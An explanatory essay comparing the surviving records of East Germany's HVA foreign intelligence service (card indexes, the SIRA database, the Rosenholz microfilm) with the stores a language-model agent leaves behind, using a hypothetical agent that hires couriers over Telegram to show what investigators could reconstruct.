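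A database called SIRA recorded the information that agents delivered. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the German Stasi Records Archive, reproduces a 1988 HVA order that required a form with every delivery. The officer had to enter the date, a short title, the kind of material, his own name, and the source's cover name, registration number and reliability. A SIRA entry could therefore show that a document on a certain subject had come from case XV 333/69, without identifying the source or reproducing the document.

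### Shredders, film and tape

The HVA began destroying its files in November 1989, as the East German state collapsed. About a hundred lorries took material to a paper mill. After citizens occupied the Stasi's headquarters on January 15, 1990, small groups of officers kept shredding day and night, starting with the most sensitive papers.

The HVA's files on about 12,600 of some 63,000 cases survived because it had already deposited them in the Stasi's main archive. Most concern minor agents. Before depositing a file, officers usually removed or blacked out anything that revealed the HVA's methods, and sometimes even cut out the cover names of West German agents.

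Officers also removed the HVA's cards from the Stasi's central index. If another department needed a card, they wrote a replacement by hand that didn't mention the HVA. Müller-Enbergs and Friis (2012), in *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality*, report that these replacements later gave archivists their only link between certain people and the HVA.

Copies of the cards survived on microfilm, which the HVA had made in case of war. The entire F16 index fitted on 63 rolls. A document from December 28, 1989, records that the central archive handed a film to the head of an HVA department. By January 1993, the CIA had a copy. In one account, a KGB officer sold it to the Americans, and in another, someone inside the HVA did. Müller-Enbergs and Friis find neither fully convincing.

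German counterintelligence named the material Rosenholz ("rosewood"). From 1993 its officers could travel to the United States and copy cards by hand, and they made 1,929 copies. Between 2000 and 2003, the United States sent Germany 381 CD-ROMs with the cards that concerned Germans.

Stephan Konopatzky of the Stasi records authority reconstructed most of the SIRA database, though people had assumed that its tapes were destroyed too. Its four surviving collections of incoming information contain more than 450,000 entries. The most important one, on politics and the military, is nearly complete for 1969 to 1987, but only 2,441 of an estimated 25,000 entries remain for 1988 and 1989.

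| Record | What it contributes | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| F16 cards | real names | about 280,000, without duplicates |
| F22 cards | type of case and officers in charge | 57,498 on film |
| Statistics sheets | a short profile without a real name | 2,038 |
| Working files | what the agent did, and how | about one in five, mostly minor |
| SIRA | what each source delivered | most entries up to 1987 |

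### What the index could prove

It is tempting to read the F16 cards as a list of spies. But the HVA made a card for anyone who interested it, including politicians it wanted to spy on. Müller-Enbergs and Friis count cards for 133,000 West Germans and 24,000 West Berliners. Only about 6,000 West Germans worked for the HVA over its entire history, so

6,000 ÷ (133,000 + 24,000) ≈ 3.8%

If nothing else is known about a West German whose name appears on a card, the chance that the person had been an agent is less than one in 25.

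The F22 card showed whether the case concerned an agent or a target, but several people could have the same number. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, other Stasi departments registered only one person in an informer's case, while the HVA could add relatives and other people connected with the agent. If a number leads to a man, his wife and a colleague, an investigator may be certain that one of them was the agent but unable to tell which. Some cards mark the main person in the case, but Müller-Enbergs warns that this person could also be someone the agent was spying on.

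Müller-Enbergs mentions signs that about 17,000 cards show false identities, some using the details of real West Germans without their knowledge. Software that sharpened the scanned images sometimes changed a letter in a name or a digit in a registration number, and a wrong digit leads to a different case. A missing card doesn't clear anyone, because the film lacks almost all surnames from "La" to "Li" and stops in the first week of January 1988.

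Rosenholz worked best when investigators already had something to match it with. They knew fairly early that a spy called "Topas" was working inside NATO, but a large investigation failed to find him. Investigators later identified him as Rupp from the film, and police arrested him in July 1993. A court sentenced him to twelve years in prison.

In Finland, the security police misread the same kind of material, the cards on an agent called "Pekka", and wrongly suspected Ambassador Alpo Rusi, a former presidential adviser. The suspicion became public, and Rusi won a slander case against the state.

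Even substantial evidence could be too little for a prosecution, as the case of "Lanze" shows. Norwegian investigators suspected a journalist of being this agent. They had the name from Rosenholz, 513 deliveries recorded in SIRA, and accounts showing payments of about 48,500 Norwegian kroner. In January 2001, they also heard thirteen witnesses, including former case officers, but only one officer identified the journalist as "Lanze". The journalist denied it. He said that a friend had passed on what he told him, and that officers had invented an agent in his name and kept the money. Prosecutors dropped the case that November for lack of evidence.

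Müller-Enbergs considers the evidence clear to an expert but legally insufficient. An outsider might be less sure, since none of the three records rules out the journalist's explanation. HVA officers wrote all three records, so an officer who had invented an agent could have produced a matching name, number and payment. A working file containing the journalist's handwriting or signed receipts might have settled the question.

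By April 1998, German prosecutors had opened investigations into all 1,553 of the last active West German agents. They dropped 1,134 of these cases (73%) for lack of suspicion or sufficient evidence, and courts convicted 181 people (12%). The CD-ROMs arrived later, so these figures are not a fair test of the complete index. But they suggest that cases were hard to prove with the files gone, even with former officers available as witnesses.

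### Six things an agent file does

The HVA's records served six functions that an investigator would want from a software agent's stores. The F16 cards and the registration number together served the first two, which were identifying the person and linking that person to a cover name.

The third is recording tasks and contacts. SIRA shows what a source delivered, but the instructions and records of meetings were in the working files. Müller-Enbergs concludes that the surviving search aids give many details but practically no context.

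Payment records are the fourth store. The Stasi's finance department kept its own accounts, so some payment records survived after the paid agents' files were gone. Rupp's judges found that he and his wife had received the equivalent of more than €300,000.

An agent file also records the means of contact. Rupp met his instructor every four to six weeks, mostly in Belgian towns, and handed over film hidden in containers such as a beer can with a screw top. He could also send coded messages from a phone box with a modified pocket calculator. None of this was on the F16 or F22 cards. Müller-Enbergs relies largely on published trial documents and Rupp's own accounts for Rupp's story.

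The last function is assessing reliability. Besides the rating on each delivery, the 1988 order let the HVA's analysts propose a review if a source came under suspicion. The review had to cover the value and reliability of what the source had supplied over a long period.

Such assessments could be badly wrong. In the 1950s, a West German journalist with the cover name "Kohle" gave the HVA what looked like a secret West German plan to attack East Germany. His file grew to eight volumes and about 2,400 pages. His case officer, Werner Großmann, who later led the HVA, was under pressure to produce results. To check the story, the HVA sent someone to the home of the secretary who had supposedly supplied the document. She shut the door when she heard the journalist's name, so the visit confirmed her address but not the story.

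The plan that East Germany published in 1959 was a forgery. It had a secrecy marking that West Germany didn't use, and it referred to East Germany's "national army" before an army of that name existed. The HVA's analysts lacked the military knowledge to notice these errors.

### Three couriers

Suppose an OpenClaw agent uses Telegram to hire three couriers for @north_quay's deliveries, and investigators seize its machine on June 30. They can read the disk, and a week later they get the provider to preserve its logs.

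The first courier has account 60417733 and drives a van. He has made forty deliveries since January, and the agent pays him by bank transfer. The second, a cyclist, made six deliveries in the second half of June and was paid through a payment app. The third, a student, made one delivery in February. @north_quay paid him in cash, and the scaffold has since deleted that session because of its age, without archiving it. In its notes, the agent calls them "the van driver", "the cyclist" and "the student". None of them uses a full name on Telegram.

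The table shows how the six functions apply to each store, assuming that the owner has fine-tuned the model on old transcripts and that the provider keeps full prompts for 30 days.

| Store | Real identity | Account linked to nickname | Tasks and contacts | Payments | Means of contact | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured working memory | account number, if recent | if recent | latest steps | latest steps | if recent | little |
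| Session transcripts | account numbers and display names | driver and cyclist | in order, with exact wording | orders and their results | yes | an examiner can judge it from results |
| Channel settings | account numbers | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Memory files | nicknames, perhaps a first name | sometimes | a summary | perhaps the usual rate | sometimes | the agent's opinion |
| Retrieval database | whatever the indexed text contains | sometimes | fragments, often out of order | fragments | fragments | fragments of opinion |
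| Fine-tuned weights | a guess | a guess | perhaps the driver's regular jobs | a guess | a guess | a guess |
| Provider's logs | account numbers | driver and cyclist | June, plus older messages still in context | orders in June | yes | an examiner can judge it from results |
| Messaging platform | usually a phone number | no | messages, if it stores them | no | yes | no |
| Payment firms | legal names of driver and cyclist | no | no | amounts and dates | perhaps an address | no |

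No single store serves every function of an agent file. The transcripts serve the most, and they also contain the details an investigator needs to use the other records. For the van driver, a transcript connects account 60417733 with both the deliveries and the bank transfers. Telegram may then supply a phone number for the account, and the bank may supply the recipient's legal name. If the phone number belongs to the person the bank names, the identification is fairly strong.

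The student is much harder to identify. A daily note might record, under a nickname, that he was late in February and that the agent shouldn't use him again. The channel settings might still list his account among several hundred others. But nothing on the disk connects the nickname to the account, and no payment firm has a record of the cash. The investigator is in much the same position as someone with both HVA indexes but no registration numbers.

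Other people's records may contain what is missing from the agent's own. Many of the surviving HVA files concern couriers, recruiters and people who lent their addresses, and Müller-Enbergs notes that these files often contain important clues to West German agents. Similarly, the student's phone or @north_quay's could still have the conversation that the scaffold removed.

### How close the resemblances are

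**Transcripts and working files.** Transcripts come closest to working files because they record what people asked the agent to do and what it then did. They are in some ways better, because a scaffold saves the exact words as they arrive, while an HVA officer often wrote up a meeting afterwards and decided what to include. But a working file could also contain photographs, handwriting and signed receipts that connected a case to a particular person, whereas a transcript connects it only to an account, which someone else may have used.

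The ranking also depends on the question. If the investigator already knows what happened and needs only a name, one line from a bank record could be more useful than the entire transcript. The transcripts rank first in the table, but they are no help if they are gone or unreadable. The provider's logs would then be the best substitute in the case of the cyclist, who worked only in June, but they would probably be useless for the student.

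The channel settings and the sender numbers in transcripts resemble a partial card index. A Telegram account number is somewhat like a registration number, because it stays the same when the person changes their display name. But the HVA used the same registration number across its card indexes, statistics sheets and SIRA, whereas a courier has one number at Telegram and another at a bank, and neither company knows the other's.

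The transcript therefore both describes the case and connects the identifiers, two functions that the HVA kept separate. After the HVA shredded its working files, investigators could still match F16 cards with SIRA entries. If an agent's transcripts disappear, the connection between account and payment may be lost too, and investigators would have to match the two by time and amount.

An allowlist can also be misread in the same way as the F16 cards. If 300 accounts had permission to write to the agent and three belonged to couriers, an account on the list has a 1% chance of belonging to a courier.

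**Memory files and case summaries.** A memory file is closest to a statistics sheet, since both reduce a long relationship to a few facts. But the sheet had set items, so a reader who saw a blank under "motive" knew that something was missing. An agent's notes have no set items, so a reader can't tell whether the agent paid a courier nothing or didn't record the amount.

Summaries can be enough for running an organisation, but they need to be checked against their sources, as do a language-model agent's notes. Markus Wolf, who led the HVA for more than thirty years, didn't study the working files. He relied on prepared information and checked it by meeting selected sources in person.

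Retrieval databases and SIRA both help people find information. SIRA recorded a document's source and date without its full text, while a retrieval database has the text, but a passage may have lost its speaker and date. OpenClaw's database is more like SIRA because it has labels for origin and session.

**Weights and an officer's recollection.** After the files were gone, former officers became an important source. At least a hundred eventually broke their oath of secrecy, and a number of department heads made extensive statements to the federal police. Their memories could be incomplete or self-serving. One former officer is the source for the claim that a particular member of parliament secretly helped Chancellor Willy Brandt survive a confidence vote in 1972. He says he found this in HVA records from 1975 onwards, but Müller-Enbergs regards it as unresolved.

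A fine-tuned model, like an intelligence officer, can answer questions without documents, but it is a less reliable source because it tends to invent answers. An officer can say that he doesn't remember, explain how he knew something and be punished for lying. The model's one advantage is that investigators can copy it and ask it the same question hundreds of times.

### Differences that cut both ways

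Software records interactions automatically, so the record doesn't depend on an officer's diligence. In SIRA's main database, only 75% of the entries identify the source, and only 28% name a person the information was about, though not every item concerned a particular person. OpenClaw's February version, by contrast, put the sender's details in the header of every Telegram message. The drawback is volume, because a scaffold records a courier and a wrong number in the same way. Investigators have to decide for themselves who was important, a judgment an HVA officer had already made when he opened a case.

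An agent's records are also much easier to copy. Rosenholz survived because the HVA had made a backup small enough to carry away. An agent's entire history can fit on a memory card, and a digital copy doesn't get scratched like the microfilm. But altered copies are just as easy to make. Investigators can compare a copy's digital fingerprint, a short number computed from its contents, with that of the original. This works only if someone recorded the original's fingerprint while it was still trustworthy, and for a copy that turns up years later, probably nobody did. How Rosenholz reached the CIA is still uncertain, but scholars can check its cards against SIRA and the surviving files. Investigators would need to check a stray transcript against other records in the same way.

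An owner may run many copies of an agent, on several machines and with several providers. The Stasi avoided duplicate work by allowing only one case at a time to have an active registration for a given person. Agents have no such registry unless someone builds one. Two copies could hire the same cyclist under different nicknames, and an investigator might count two couriers. They could also use the name "the student" for two different people. Scattered records also help investigators, because losing one machine doesn't destroy all the records. The HVA kept its most important files in one archive, and its own officers destroyed nearly all of it in a few months.

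The last difference is that nobody vouches for an entry in a language-model agent's record. Every delivery to the HVA came with the name of an officer, whom a superior could question at the time and a prosecutor could call as a witness later. If an agent notes that the van driver is dependable, there is no named person to ask whether the note rests on forty successful deliveries or on the driver's own assurance.

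An official's word was no guarantee either. Großmann vouched for "Kohle" and had good reasons to want him to be genuine. The journalist in the "Lanze" case accused officers of inventing an agent for money. A scaffold makes its records automatically, so they are not influenced by a wish for promotion or money. In the van driver's case, an investigator can count the deliveries in the transcripts and ask the recipients whether the parcels arrived, without relying on the agent's opinion.
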